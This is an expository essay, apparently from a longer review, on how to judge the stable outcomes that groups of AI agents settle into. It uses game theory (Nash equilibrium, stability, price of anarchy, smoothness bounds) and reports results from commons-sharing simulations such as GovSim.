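# How to judge the outcomes that groups of AI agents settle into when stability and welfare come apart

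## Equilibrium, stability and welfare in groups of AI agents

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions, for itself or for someone else, and responds to what others do. People already use such agents to trade, set prices, write software and run errands online, and the agents increasingly deal with one another. When a group of them interacts for long enough, its behaviour often settles into a lasting pattern, such as a price that sellers stop undercutting, a rate at which everybody draws on a shared server, or a convention about who goes first. Some of these patterns serve everyone, but others that last just as well waste most of what the group could have had, or depend on mistreating some members or people outside the group. Stability alone is therefore not an adequate standard for judging them. The word has at least three meanings, and a pattern can be stable in all three while everyone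 in it does badly.

### Agents, principals and payoffs

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tends to reserve the word "agent" for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but concedes that the border between an agent and an "AI system" is unclear. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, defines an agent, or player, more broadly, as anything that selects actions according to a strategy. A strategy is a complete plan for what to do in every situation that could come up.

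An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, as a broker acts for a client or a manager for shareholders. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies the economic theory and common law of these relationships to AI. The classic problem in both is an agent that serves its principal badly. Groups of agents raise a different problem, because all the principals can end up worse off even when every agent serves its own principal faithfully. Hammond and colleagues give the low-stakes example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This is convenient when one person has such an assistant, but when everyone does, nobody can book a table.

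A payoff is the number that a game or simulation assigns to an agent's result. In game theory, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains, payoffs express how the players themselves evaluate a consequence, which can be money, victory or even a feeling of guilt. In a simulation, payoffs are usually just points awarded by whoever wrote the rules, so a high score need not mean that anybody is happier. Similarly, Hammond and colleagues use "welfare" for the extent to which a group of agents achieves its objectives, and state that they do not mean wellbeing. A claim about welfare therefore needs to specify how welfare is measured and whose results count.

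### How a pattern forms without a designer

Imitation is enough. Suppose that people copy whoever seems to be doing better, with a probability that rises with the expected gain. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) connects this habit to the replicator equation, which biologists also use for reproduction. If x is the share of a population that follows some strategy, x changes at the rate

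x × (average payoff of that strategy − average payoff in the whole population).

Strategies that earn more than the average payoff become more common, and those that earn less become rarer. This can happen even if no agent understands the game or wants the resulting outcome.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users, each with an assistant built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind today's chatbots. Each user's setup consisted of a model and an instruction to be either selfish or public-spirited. Users compared payoffs with a random peer and tended to copy the setup that earned more. In games among 64 players, selfish assistants took over and collective results were poor, although no user had chosen that result.

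Agents can also converge by reacting to their own experience. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired off members of a group of 24 agents and asked each to name one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five encounters, and the prompt did not mention a wider group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using a single letter by about the fifteenth round, and groups as large as 200 also reached agreement. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that one cannot distinguish such behaviour from models repeating their training data, which may well have included this well-known "naming game". This is a serious objection to the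 claim that the agents invented a convention, but less so to the narrower claim that a group can settle into one particular pattern without anyone having picked it.

### Nash equilibrium, with four players

The standard tool for describing where such processes come to rest dates from 1950, when the mathematician John Nash defined what economists now call a Nash equilibrium. It is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each player's strategy is a best response to all the others. In symbols, for every player i and every alternative strategy t,

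uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(t, s₋ᵢ),

where u is the payoff, sᵢ is the player's own strategy and s₋ᵢ is what everybody else does. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, offer a handy check: if all the players announced their strategies at once, nobody would want to reconsider. They also point out that the idea does not require clever players. An equilibrium can simply be the resting point of a process in which individuals keep adjusting towards whatever pays better, which is the reading that suits populations of software best.

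The definition covers only a player who changes strategy alone, so a group can be in equilibrium even if it would gain a great deal by changing strategies together. The public goods game is an example. Four players each start with one unit and either contribute it to a common pot or keep it. The pot doubles, and all four share it equally, including those who put nothing in. A player's payoff is half the number of contributors, plus 1 if that player kept the unit.

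| Contributors | Each contributor gets | Each withholder gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | – | 8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 4 |

A player who contributes gives up 1 and gets 0.5 back, and each of the other three players also gets 0.5. Contributing therefore lowers the player's own payoff by 0.5, whatever the others do, and raises the group total by 1. If all four contribute, each earns 2, but a player who switched to withholding would earn 2.5. If all four withhold, each earns 1, and a player who switched to contributing would earn only 0.5. In a single round, the only equilibrium is for everyone to withhold, which yields a total of 4 out of a possible 8. Economists call the ratio of the best achievable total to the total at the worst equilibrium the "price of anarchy", which here is 2.

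This is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if all do so. The public goods game is one whenever the multiplier is greater than 1 but smaller than the number of players. With a multiplier of 2, a contributor in a group of 64 gets back only about 0.03 of the unit contributed. Willis and colleagues used that multiplier for groups of four and groups of 64. On a scale where 0 is the worst possible total and 1 the best, their imitating populations ended at 0.65 in groups of four and 0.04 in groups of 64. They attribute the better result in small groups mainly to cooperators who are grouped together by chance and do so well that others copy them. The larger private return on a contribution probably also helps.

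The equilibrium does not reliably predict what players will do. In January 1950, Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran an experiment at the RAND Corporation on the two-player version of the problem, now known as the prisoner's dilemma. Their subjects, like those in many later experiments, often cooperated to some degree. Holt and Roth conclude that cooperation can occur when it is not an equilibrium, but is hard to sustain. When players expect to meet again, they can reward and punish one another, so a repeated game may have several equilibria, some far better than others.

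### Three meanings of stability

In *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions*, Grimm and Wissel (1997) collected 163 definitions of 70 stability concepts and concluded that the general term "stability" was too ambiguous to be useful. For groups of AI agents, three senses of the term need to be separated.

People often call a Nash equilibrium stable, meaning that no one gains by deviating alone. This kind of stability depends only on payoffs, not on how behavior changes over time or responds to a disturbance.

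In a stricter sense, a pattern is stable if it recovers from a small disturbance. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) describes a population as stable if, after a small proportion of it mutates, it eventually evolves back to where it was. The unqualified word "stability" is best kept for this sense, which often agrees with Nash's. Where every player would do strictly worse by deviating, the replicator equation returns the population to its earlier state after a small disturbance. Universal withholding is stable in this way because a stray contributor earns 0.5 while the withholders around it earn 1.5, so nobody copies the contributor.

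But an equilibrium can be unstable. If exactly half the drivers in a country keep left and half keep right, both sides are equally dangerous, so no driver gains by switching, and the arrangement is a Nash equilibrium. But if one driver in a hundred changes sides, the more popular side becomes safer, more drivers join it, and the even split never returns. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) includes a similar textbook case, a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. The dynamics lead away from the equilibrium in which both players randomise and towards one of the pure outcomes.

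Once a whole group of the letter-naming agents uses one letter, an agent that departs from it alone loses 50 instead of gaining 100, so the payoffs make the convention a firm equilibrium. Ashery and colleagues tested how well such conventions hold by planting agents that always used a rival letter. Depending on the model and the letter, the planted agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to overturn the convention. Groups running one model, Llama 3.1, abandoned the weaker of two letters without any planted agents. Whether a convention recovers from a disturbance therefore depends on how the agents actually behave as well as on the payoffs that make it an equilibrium. The two letters paid exactly the same, so the more stable convention was no better for anyone. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the thresholds for current ones may be quite different.

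The last sense is persistence, the bare fact that something continues to exist. The ecologist Holling, in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), argued for keeping it apart from recovery, and his main example was the forests of eastern Canada. An insect called the spruce budworm is very rare there for decades, then multiplies and kills most of the mature fir, after which the insects die back and young trees fill the gaps. The numbers swing wildly, so the forest is unstable in the sense of recovery. Yet it has gone on this way since at least the early 1700s, and the swings are part of the reason, since without the outbreaks fir would crowd out the other trees. Lake Michigan's trout went the other way. The annual catch stayed around six million pounds from 1898 to 1940, with no obvious sign of trouble, and by the 1950s the trout were almost extinct. (Holling called the capacity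 to persist "resilience". Grimm and Wissel use that word for recovery, which rather proves their point about the terminology.)

Anyone who claims that an outcome persists also has to say what persists. The pricing pattern in a market may continue after a company replaces every agent in it, and a fishery may outlast the people who fished in it.

### Stable outcomes that are bad

Withholding contributions in the public goods game passes all three tests. No agent gains by being the only one to contribute, the group returns to withholding after an agent tries contributing, and it can continue this way indefinitely while earning half of what it could. Measuring survival would not reveal this failure, because nothing dies.

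A collective failure is easier to notice when agents share a common-pool resource, a stock that many can draw on and that regrows only if they leave enough of it. Willis and colleagues included one in their simulations. Under their rules, four users share a stock of 16 units, and each takes either 2 or 4 in the first round. If all take 2, half the stock remains and grows back in full, so twenty such rounds bring each user 40. If all take 4, the stock is permanently gone after one round and each user ends with only 4. Anyone who checks whether the resource has survived will notice this failure. Something similar has already happened outside simulations, when AI crawlers competing to download training data sent so much traffic to certain small code-hosting sites that the sites went down.

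Checking for survival can also give a bad outcome a good score. Suppose several agents allocate irrigation water to ten farms, and their operator judges them by whether the reservoir stays above a certain level. The agents learn to refuse every request, so the farms close and the reservoir stays full year after year. This is a degenerate outcome, meaning one that is stable but scores well only because the activity or the members that gave it value have disappeared.

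An outcome is exploitative if it is stable and some parties gain by keeping others below what they would get under a feasible alternative. Suppose four delivery firms use AI agents to schedule a shared loading dock. Three of the agents have settled into taking the daytime slots, worth 5 to each firm, and they block the fourth agent whenever it tries for one. The fourth firm accepts the 3 a.m. slot, worth 1, because it would otherwise get 0. Rotating the slots would give every firm 4. Both arrangements are worth 16 in total, and the dock runs smoothly under both, so neither fact is a reason to prefer one to the other.

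### Five standards

Examples like these have pushed people towards different standards of success, and five of them recur.

Survival and stability: a good outcome is one that lasts, or that recovers when something disturbs it.

Total welfare adds up the results of everyone on the list and compares the sum with the best the group could have achieved.

A standard of distribution concerns how the members share the gains. One measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when all members have the same amount, towards 1, when one member has everything.

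Judging an outcome by the welfare of everyone affected means counting the agents, their principals, and outsiders. Outsiders include the customers of sellers whose agents jointly keep prices high.

Some would judge the outcome by how the group reached it, whether those who live with it had a say, and whether they can still change it.

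## The case for judging by survival and stability

Many researchers check survival before anything else, though few think an outcome is good simply because it lasts. Some of the best-known results on how AI agents share a resource are survival figures. In the strongest version of this view, groups are worth comparing on other grounds only if they avoid collapse and recover from ordinary disturbances.

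### Why survival might come first

Collapse is often irreversible, whereas a bad arrangement that survives can still improve. The delivery firms in the loading-dock example can switch to a rotation next month, and the firm with the 3 a.m. slot will have been worse off only until then. If the firms had wrecked the dock, they would have no slots to rotate. The loss from a collapse includes everything the group would have gained afterwards, so it is larger the longer the group could have lasted.

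Small risks also accumulate. If a group has a constant chance p of making a fatal mistake in each round, its chance of surviving T rounds is (1 − p)^T. A group with a one-in-a-thousand risk per day would probably survive a month of testing, but it has about a 31% chance of collapsing within a year.

Survival is also easier to observe than welfare. Comparing two ways of dividing a catch requires a view on whether a ton of fish is worth as much to one party as to another, and on whether people who never fish count at all. Anyone can check whether the lake still contains fish without settling those questions. This makes survival a useful test when agents act for principals who disagree about values.

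The case for stability, meaning an outcome's ability to recover from disruption, is more practical. Nobody can plan around a good outcome that one careless new agent can destroy. A hospital that uses agents to allocate beds would presumably prefer a decent allocation that works every night to an ideal one that fails whenever a supplier updates its software.

These arguments don't all support the same conclusion. The irreversibility of collapse is a reason to protect the resource and those who depend on it, but not whatever pattern of behaviour they have settled into. Stability makes an exploitative pattern worse, because the pattern will return after every attempt at reform. Similarly, reliability adds value only to an outcome that is already worth having.

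### How GovSim measures survival

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced a benchmark that many later studies have reused, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, or GovSim. Five agents, all running the same LLM, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. (Two other versions use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.) Each simulated month has three steps:

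1. Every agent privately chooses how much to catch, and all the catches happen at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake contains, the program hands out the fish at random, ton by ton.
2. The agents learn what everyone caught and discuss it in ordinary language.
3. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If h(t) is the stock at the start of month t and H(t) is the group's total catch, then

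h(t + 1) = min(100, 2 × (h(t) − H(t))).

Once the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good and nobody can catch anything more. A run lasts at most 12 months. From a full lake, the most the group can take without shrinking the stock is 50 tons, or 10 per agent. The two survival measures are

survival time m = the last month t in which h(t) > 5,

survival rate q = (number of runs in which m = 12) ÷ (number of runs).

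Here are the results of five simple policies under these rules.

| What each agent tries to catch | Stock at the start of each month | Survival time | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tons in month 1 | 100, 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 12 tons every month | 100, 80, 40, 0 | 3 | 160 |
| 10 tons every month | 100 throughout | 12 | 600 |
| 10 tons for 11 months, then 20 | 100 throughout | 12 | 650 |
| 1 ton every month | 100 throughout | 12 | 60 |

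Raising the catch from 10 tons to 12 empties the lake in three months and reduces the group's total by almost three quarters, which illustrates the argument from irreversibility. But survival time cannot distinguish between the three policies that score perfectly on it, even though their totals are 60, 600 and 650. Piatti and colleagues argue that no single number can capture the state of such a game, and they also report total gain, efficiency, equality and overuse. Other work gives survival more emphasis. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, uses a combined score whose weights favour survival time, survival rate and low overuse.

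### Results from 2024 to 2026

The first results are now mainly of historical interest. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for the full year in 8 of its 15 runs, a survival rate of 53.3%. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never did, and several emptied the resource in the first month.

Greed does not seem to have been the main problem. When Piatti and colleagues asked models in isolation how much to harvest, the models chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Reminding agents how much each could harvest without shrinking the stock lengthened survival by four months on average. Groups that could not talk overused the resource by 22% more than groups that could. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing version, with only three runs per setup, and found a similar divide. Large models sustained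 the lake with or without the reminder, while smaller ones failed without it. In mixed groups, strong models could also lead weaker ones to harvest less.

GovSim also includes a test of recovery. Piatti and colleagues gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle into a cooperative pattern, then added a newcomer that cared only about its own profit and knew nothing about the group's history. The survival rate was 33.3%, compared with 53.3% without the newcomer, and the average gain per agent was 34.8 units instead of 66.0. In some runs the original agents talked the newcomer into taking less. The cooperative pattern was therefore stable against this disturbance in some runs but not in others, which the undisturbed runs would not show.

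Later versions of the fishery test make it harder to say what has to survive. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer models and added a subsistence need of seven tons per agent per month. An agent that cannot cover this from its catch or savings drops out permanently. With plenty of fish, 72.5% of groups lasted all 12 rounds, but only 52.5% did so without anyone starving, so in a fifth of the runs the lake survived but at least one agent starved. When the agents could write and vote on their own laws, the two figures rose to 85.0% and 75.0%, although the improvement is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five agents, 25% of the law-making groups lasted, and 2.5% lasted without starvation. Even the stricter measure allows the group to shrink, because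 an agent that the others vote to expel does not count as starved.

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, instead measured a group's survival time as the first round in which any agent died or the stock fell to a minimum level. The agents were not told how harvests translate into payoffs and had to learn this from experience. The agents could punish one another, learn from peers who were doing well, and vote on a norm for the whole group. Groups with neither social learning nor a shared norm lasted about 16 rounds, compared with an average of about 21.

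Under this definition, a group can also fail by being too careful. Where fish regrew quickly, some groups of smaller models that started out altruistic took too little and starved while the lake stayed healthy. A measure based only on the stock would have counted these groups as successes, just as it would count the agents that refuse all irrigation water. Requiring the members to survive too fixes this, but it weakens the claim that survival is neutral about values, because somebody has to decide whose death counts as a collapse. Rehm and Gupta and colleagues made different choices about this.

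In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) report the longest runs. They removed the conversations from GovSim and prompted each agent to work out a division of labour from the shared situation and its own public label, instead of predicting what the others would do. On average, the resource lasted for 85% of the 12 rounds with this prompt, 59% with the best alternative and 27% with a plain reasoning prompt. Because these figures are shares of rounds, they are not comparable with the 2024 survival rate. In the pasture version, the resource lasted for 72% of the rounds with the new prompt and 50% with its closest rival, but total gains were almost the same, at 254 and 257, because the groups with the new prompt took less per round.

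Yuan and colleagues then extended the game to 120 rounds. In the fishery, groups using their prompt kept the lake at full capacity almost to the end. But half of the pasture runs had collapsed by round 12, and half of the pollution runs by round 28. The agents had usually been harvesting almost exactly half of the stock, which was the sustainable amount. Then, in a single round, they divided up all of it, and the resource collapsed.

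This is probably the best experimental support for putting survival first. Half the pollution runs had collapsed by round 28, which implies a risk of about 2.4% per round if the risk was constant. At that rate, about three quarters of the groups would have survived a 12-round test, but most of those would have collapsed by round 120, even though they were making the right decision nearly every time. The agents all ran one mid-sized model with extended reasoning switched off, so stronger models may make mistakes far less often. They would still need a very low error rate to last thousands of rounds.

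### Practice at enforcing rules

Order may also be useful before it protects anything in particular. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) trained populations of 12 simple agents by trial and error to gather berries on a grid. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous. An agent that ate a poisonous berry began, 100 steps later, to earn only 1 point per berry. The delay made it very hard to learn which berry had caused the drop.

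The agents could also punish each other with a beam, which took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. Each population had one of three sets of rules. The first had no taboo. Under the second, eating the poisonous berry gave an agent a mark that the others could see, and anyone who hit a marked agent with the beam received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. The third kept this taboo and added a pointless one, so that eating one particular harmless berry led to the same mark.

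Without a taboo, the populations never learned to avoid the poison. The useful taboo helped, and populations that also had the pointless one avoided poison even better and punished more accurately. Some populations with only the useful taboo relapsed into punishing innocent agents, but none with both did. This is probably because a second taboo produces more violations early on, which gives agents more practice at spotting and punishing them. Köster and colleagues also describe a 2019 simulation in which groups with pointless rules that imposed little burden kept more of their members when confidence in the group's ability to enforce its important rules fell.

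The benefit to welfare was smaller than these results might suggest. The pointless taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training, partly because even a justified punishment reduced that total by 20 points. The researchers also supplied the taboos and the rewards for enforcing them, so the agents never had to work out which rules were worth having. The two taboos looked the same to the agents, and a population trained this way would presumably enforce a harmful taboo just as reliably. The experiment is good evidence that a working system of enforcement is valuable as a means, but its value here came from helping the agents avoid poison.

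### When the agents know the end date

Judging by survival has a more basic problem when a game has a fixed last round. In the table above, a group that fishes sustainably for 11 months and empties the lake in the twelfth catches 650 tons, 50 more than a group that leaves the lake full. If only the total catch through month 12 counts, emptying the lake at the end is the best possible play.

For their 120-round fishery, Yuan and colleagues plot the share of runs in which the fish stock is still alive at each round. They point out that the curve for their own method falls at the end, when preserving the stock has no remaining value. The curves for two rival methods fall earlier, because those groups ruined the fishery. A falling survival curve can therefore reflect either good play or failure. To tell which, one has to look at when the curve fell and how large the stock was just before.

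A known end date can also cause genuine collapses. Suppose all five agents will take as much as they can in month 12. If one of them leaves a ton in a depleted lake in month 11, it becomes two tons, of which that agent can expect a fifth, or 0.4 tons. A selfish agent therefore does better to take the whole ton in month 11. Every agent can work this out, so they all empty the lake that month. The same reasoning then applies to month 10, and so on back to the first month, when the group empties the lake for a total of 100 tons instead of the 650 it could have caught over the 12 months.

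Defenders of survival can reply that real systems rarely have a known end. Fisheries, markets and shared servers have no scheduled last day, and GovSim's original instructions to agents are likewise only to maximise income "in the long run over many months". Without a known final round, agents can't reason backward from it to abandon restraint earlier. If everything has a probability p of ending after each month, a group that keeps taking 50 tons a month can expect a total of 50/p tons, while emptying a full lake yields 100 tons at once. Preserving the lake is therefore better whenever p is below one half, which is true of almost any real fishery.

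But that margin is wide only because the fish double every month. By the same calculation, preserving a stock that regrows by only 2% per round is better only if the chance of ending is below about 2% per round. People most want to protect slow-growing resources, but using them up may well give current users a larger total gain.

Some deployments of AI agents do have a known end, such as a contract that expires, a model with an announced retirement date or a computing budget that lapses at the end of the year. Using up such a budget by its last day can be sensible, and penalising it would reward waste. But when others will need the resource afterwards, as with a lake or a shared server, the evaluator has to count what the remaining stock is worth to them, so the 650-ton policy is best only if nobody wants to fish in month 13.

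## The case for judging by total welfare

Survival time could not distinguish the three GovSim policies, but total catch can rank them. Judged by total welfare, one outcome is better than another if the results for everyone affected add up to more. Philosophers call this a utilitarian ranking. Whose results to include in the sum is a separate question.

### Reasons for adding

Total welfare gives equal weight to a unit gained by any agent, regardless of who arrived first or has the richer principal. It also rises whenever a change helps some agents and hurts none. Survival scores and most measures of inequality don't always improve after such a change. For example, a GovSim group could raise its catch from 60 tons to 600 without improving its survival score.

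The product of positive payoffs also treats all agents alike and rises with every such improvement, but it gives more weight to a unit that goes to an agent with little. A utilitarian therefore has to explain why every unit should count equally. The economist John Harsanyi supplied an argument in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Suppose someone must choose a schedule for the shared loading dock without knowing which of the four firms they will own, and has an equal chance of owning each. If the payoffs are 5, 5, 5 and 1, the expected payoff is 16 ÷ 4 = 4. The expected payoff is always the total divided by the number of firms, so anyone who maximises it will choose the schedule with the largest total.

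Harsanyi had a second argument that needs no imaginary chooser. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains it with very little mathematics. The argument has two main assumptions. The first is that the value of a gamble is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The second is that if two gambles are equally good for each person, they are equally good overall.

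Now toss a coin. In one gamble, Ann and Bob both win a prize on heads and neither wins on tails. In the other, only Ann wins on heads and only Bob wins on tails. Each has an even chance of a prize either way, so the gambles are equally good. If V is the overall value of an outcome,

½V(both) + ½V(neither) = ½V(only Ann) + ½V(only Bob).

If V(neither) is 0, then V(both) = V(only Ann) + V(only Bob), which is a sum. A critic who cares about equality will deny that the gambles are equally good, because the second guarantees a winner and a loser and the first never does. The critic can accept that when outcomes are certain, what is equally good for everyone is equally good overall, but deny that this holds for gambles.

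### Welfare efficiency and the two prices

A total of 650 tons means little without knowing what was possible. Willis and colleagues therefore report welfare efficiency,

(U − U_min) ÷ (U_max − U_min),

where U is the total payoff the group achieved, and U_min and U_max are the lowest and highest totals the game allows. The price of anarchy, by contrast, concerns only the worst equilibrium. The price of stability, as Roughgarden and Tardos (2007) explain in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, uses the best equilibrium instead. Both are ratios of at least 1 when one divides the larger number by the smaller.

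One game that Willis and colleagues used shows how the three differ. Each of four players either keeps one unit or spends it on preventing a disaster. If at least two spend it, all four receive 2.

| Players who pay | Group total | Welfare efficiency | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.14 | yes |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | 9 | 0.86 | no |
| 4 | 8 | 0.71 | no |

In a single round, if we ignore equilibria in which players randomise, the price of anarchy is 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 and the price of stability is 10 ÷ 10 = 1. The worst result comes when one player sacrifices in vain, but it is also wasteful for everyone to sacrifice. Willis and colleagues found that groups did best in this game when only about half the assistants had public-spirited instructions, because groups with a larger share sacrificed more than they needed to. A high rate of cooperation is therefore a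 poor substitute for measuring welfare.

The price of stability, which is based on the best equilibrium, is the relevant measure when a designer can propose an arrangement that agents then have no reason to leave. If nobody coordinates the agents, it is safer to plan for the worst equilibrium and use the price of anarchy.

### Pigou's two roads

The standard example of an inefficient equilibrium goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Many drivers must get from one town to another. The long road always takes one hour. The short road takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, so it is never slower than the long one. Everyone therefore takes the short road and spends an hour driving.

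If a planner could send a fraction x of the drivers down the short road, the average time would be

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x²,

which is lowest at x = ½. Half the drivers would then take an hour and half would take 30 minutes, for an average of ¾ of an hour. The price of anarchy is 1 ÷ ¾ = 4/3. Nobody is worse off under the planner's split than at the equilibrium, but the split is not stable, because any driver on the long road could save half an hour by switching.

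Roughgarden and Tardos report that 4/3 is also the limit for any road network if each road's travel time is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic and each driver is a negligible part of that traffic. The ratio can exceed 4/3 when travel time rises more steeply with traffic. If the short road takes x¹⁰ hours, the equilibrium trip still takes an hour, but the best average falls to about 0.28 hours, so the ratio is about 3.5. The ratio grows without limit as the power increases.

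Extra options can also make an equilibrium worse. Suppose drivers choose between two routes, each with one stretch that takes an hour and one that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers using that stretch. Traffic divides evenly, and everyone's trip takes 1.5 hours. If the city then opens an instant shortcut that lets drivers use both x-hour stretches, everyone does so and the trip takes 2 hours. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) applies this to selfish AI agents that learn by trial and error, whose welfare can fall when they are given more actions, even if nothing has gone wrong in training.

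### Roughgarden's guarantee

For some games, we can prove that no equilibrium is very bad. Roughgarden's *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (2015) shows that many of these proofs use the same short argument, which he calls a smoothness argument. Let s be an equilibrium, s* the best outcome, Cᵢ agent i's cost and C the total cost.

1. At an equilibrium no agent gains by switching alone, so none gains by switching to what it would do in the best outcome: Cᵢ(s) ≤ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ).
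2. Adding this up over all agents gives C(s) ≤ Σ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ). The right-hand side is a total of imaginary costs, each for one agent that switches while the others stay put.
3. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every pair of outcomes, those imaginary costs come to at most λC(s*) + μC(s). Roughly, this limits how much the agents' choices can hurt one another.
4. Therefore C(s) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s), and if μ is below 1, C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C(s*).

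In a congestion game, agents choose among shared resources that get slower as more agents use them. Take a server whose delay is a times its number of users. Suppose z agents use it at the equilibrium and y agents would use it in the best outcome. An agent that switches to it alone finds at most z + 1 users there, itself included, so the imaginary costs on this server are at most a · y(z + 1). For whole numbers,

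y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

The server's total delay is ay² in the best outcome and az² at the equilibrium, so λ is 5/3 and μ is 1/3. Adding a fixed delay does not change these values. The price of anarchy is therefore at most (5/3) ÷ (2/3) = 5/2. This is higher than the bound of 4/3 for roads because each agent here makes up a noticeable share of the traffic.

Some games reach that limit. Suppose that three agents share six servers, A1 to A3 and B1 to B3, and that a server's delay in minutes equals its number of users. Each agent has a short plan and a long one:

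| Agent | Short plan | Long plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, B1 | A2, A3, B2 |
| 2 | A2, B2 | A1, A3, B3 |
| 3 | A3, B3 | A1, A2, B1 |

If all the agents use their short plans, each needs 2 minutes and the total is 6. If all use their long plans, each needs 5 minutes and the total is 15. An agent that switches alone from its long plan to its short one shares one server with two others and the second with one other, so it still needs 3 + 2 = 5 minutes. Since no agent gains by switching alone, the outcome where all use their long plans is an equilibrium, even though its total time is 5/2 times that of the best outcome.

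The same limit applies to agents that never reach an equilibrium, provided they learn without regret. This means that, over many rounds, each agent's average cost is no higher than that of the best single choice it could have made every time. Step 1 only compares an agent's cost with the cost of one fixed alternative, so it holds on average for such a learner. Step 3 holds for every outcome, equilibrium or not. The group's average cost over time is therefore at most 2.5 times the best possible, plus an error that shrinks towards zero. Several simple learning algorithms have the no-regret property, and agents can use them without understanding the game. If agents make small mistakes, so that each one's cost is up to 10% above what it could get by switching alone, the limit rises from 2.5 to about 2.9.

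*Learning in Games* (2016) gives comparable figures of 1.58 for auctions where the highest bidder pays its own bid and 2 for auctions where all bidders pay. These results are the strongest support for inferring from an outcome's stability that it is tolerable. But the guarantee is modest, since a group at the limit of 5/2 wastes 60% of what it spends.

Typical results may be much better. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, show that common kinds of learners move away from the bad equilibria behind the 5/2 figure. In the six-server example, the long plan is as good as the short one only if both other agents are certain to use their long plans. If there is any doubt, the short plan is strictly better, and the group drifts towards the best outcome. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*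 (2026) shows how to calculate the limit from how firmly the agents, taken together, prefer their equilibrium choices. A firmer preference tightens step 1 and so gives a better guarantee.

Learners can also do much worse than we would expect from the equilibrium figures. *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) studies large populations that react strongly to the delays they experience. Everyone rushes to the uncongested route and then back again, so the traffic never settles. Where delay grows with the fourth power of traffic, the average delay can reach 16 times the lowest possible. The paper notes that this doesn't contradict Roughgarden's guarantee, which covers a learning process only while average regret stays small. Nobody has proved that agents built on language models learn without regret, but an operator who knows how the options not taken would have performed can use the agents'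 logs to check whether they do.

### Games without a guarantee

Many games have no such limit. In the public goods game, the price of anarchy equals the multiplier on contributions, so 64 players with a multiplier of 60 can end up with a sixtieth of the welfare they could have had. *Cities at Play* (2026) describes neighbourhood-choice games where equilibrium welfare can be a vanishingly small share of the best total.

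In other games only the worst equilibria are bad. Suppose ten agents each need a data feed, and those who choose the same feed split its price equally. One feed costs 10 and the other 1.1. If all ten use the expensive feed, each pays 1, and an agent that switched alone would pay 1.1. No agent switches, so they pay 10 in total, although everyone using the cheap feed is also an equilibrium. The price of anarchy is about 9 and the price of stability is 1, so someone can prevent nearly all of the loss just by announcing the cheap feed at the outset. Roughgarden and Tardos show that in more complicated cost-sharing networks even the best equilibrium can cost more than the optimum, but with ten agents it never costs more than about 2.9 times as much.

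Smoothness arguments also fail when agents don't bear all the costs that matter. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) points out that they don't apply if the agents' own costs add up to less than the system's total cost in even one outcome. This is normally the case when agents harm outsiders, so a proof that covers the sellers' losses provides no assurance about their customers' losses.

### Are the payoffs comparable?

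Adding payoffs makes sense only if a unit of payoff is worth the same to each agent. Suppose two agents compete for an hour of computing time, and one developer scores success from 0 to 10 while the other uses 0 to 100. Maximising the sum will usually give the hour to the second agent, simply because its developer chose a larger scale.

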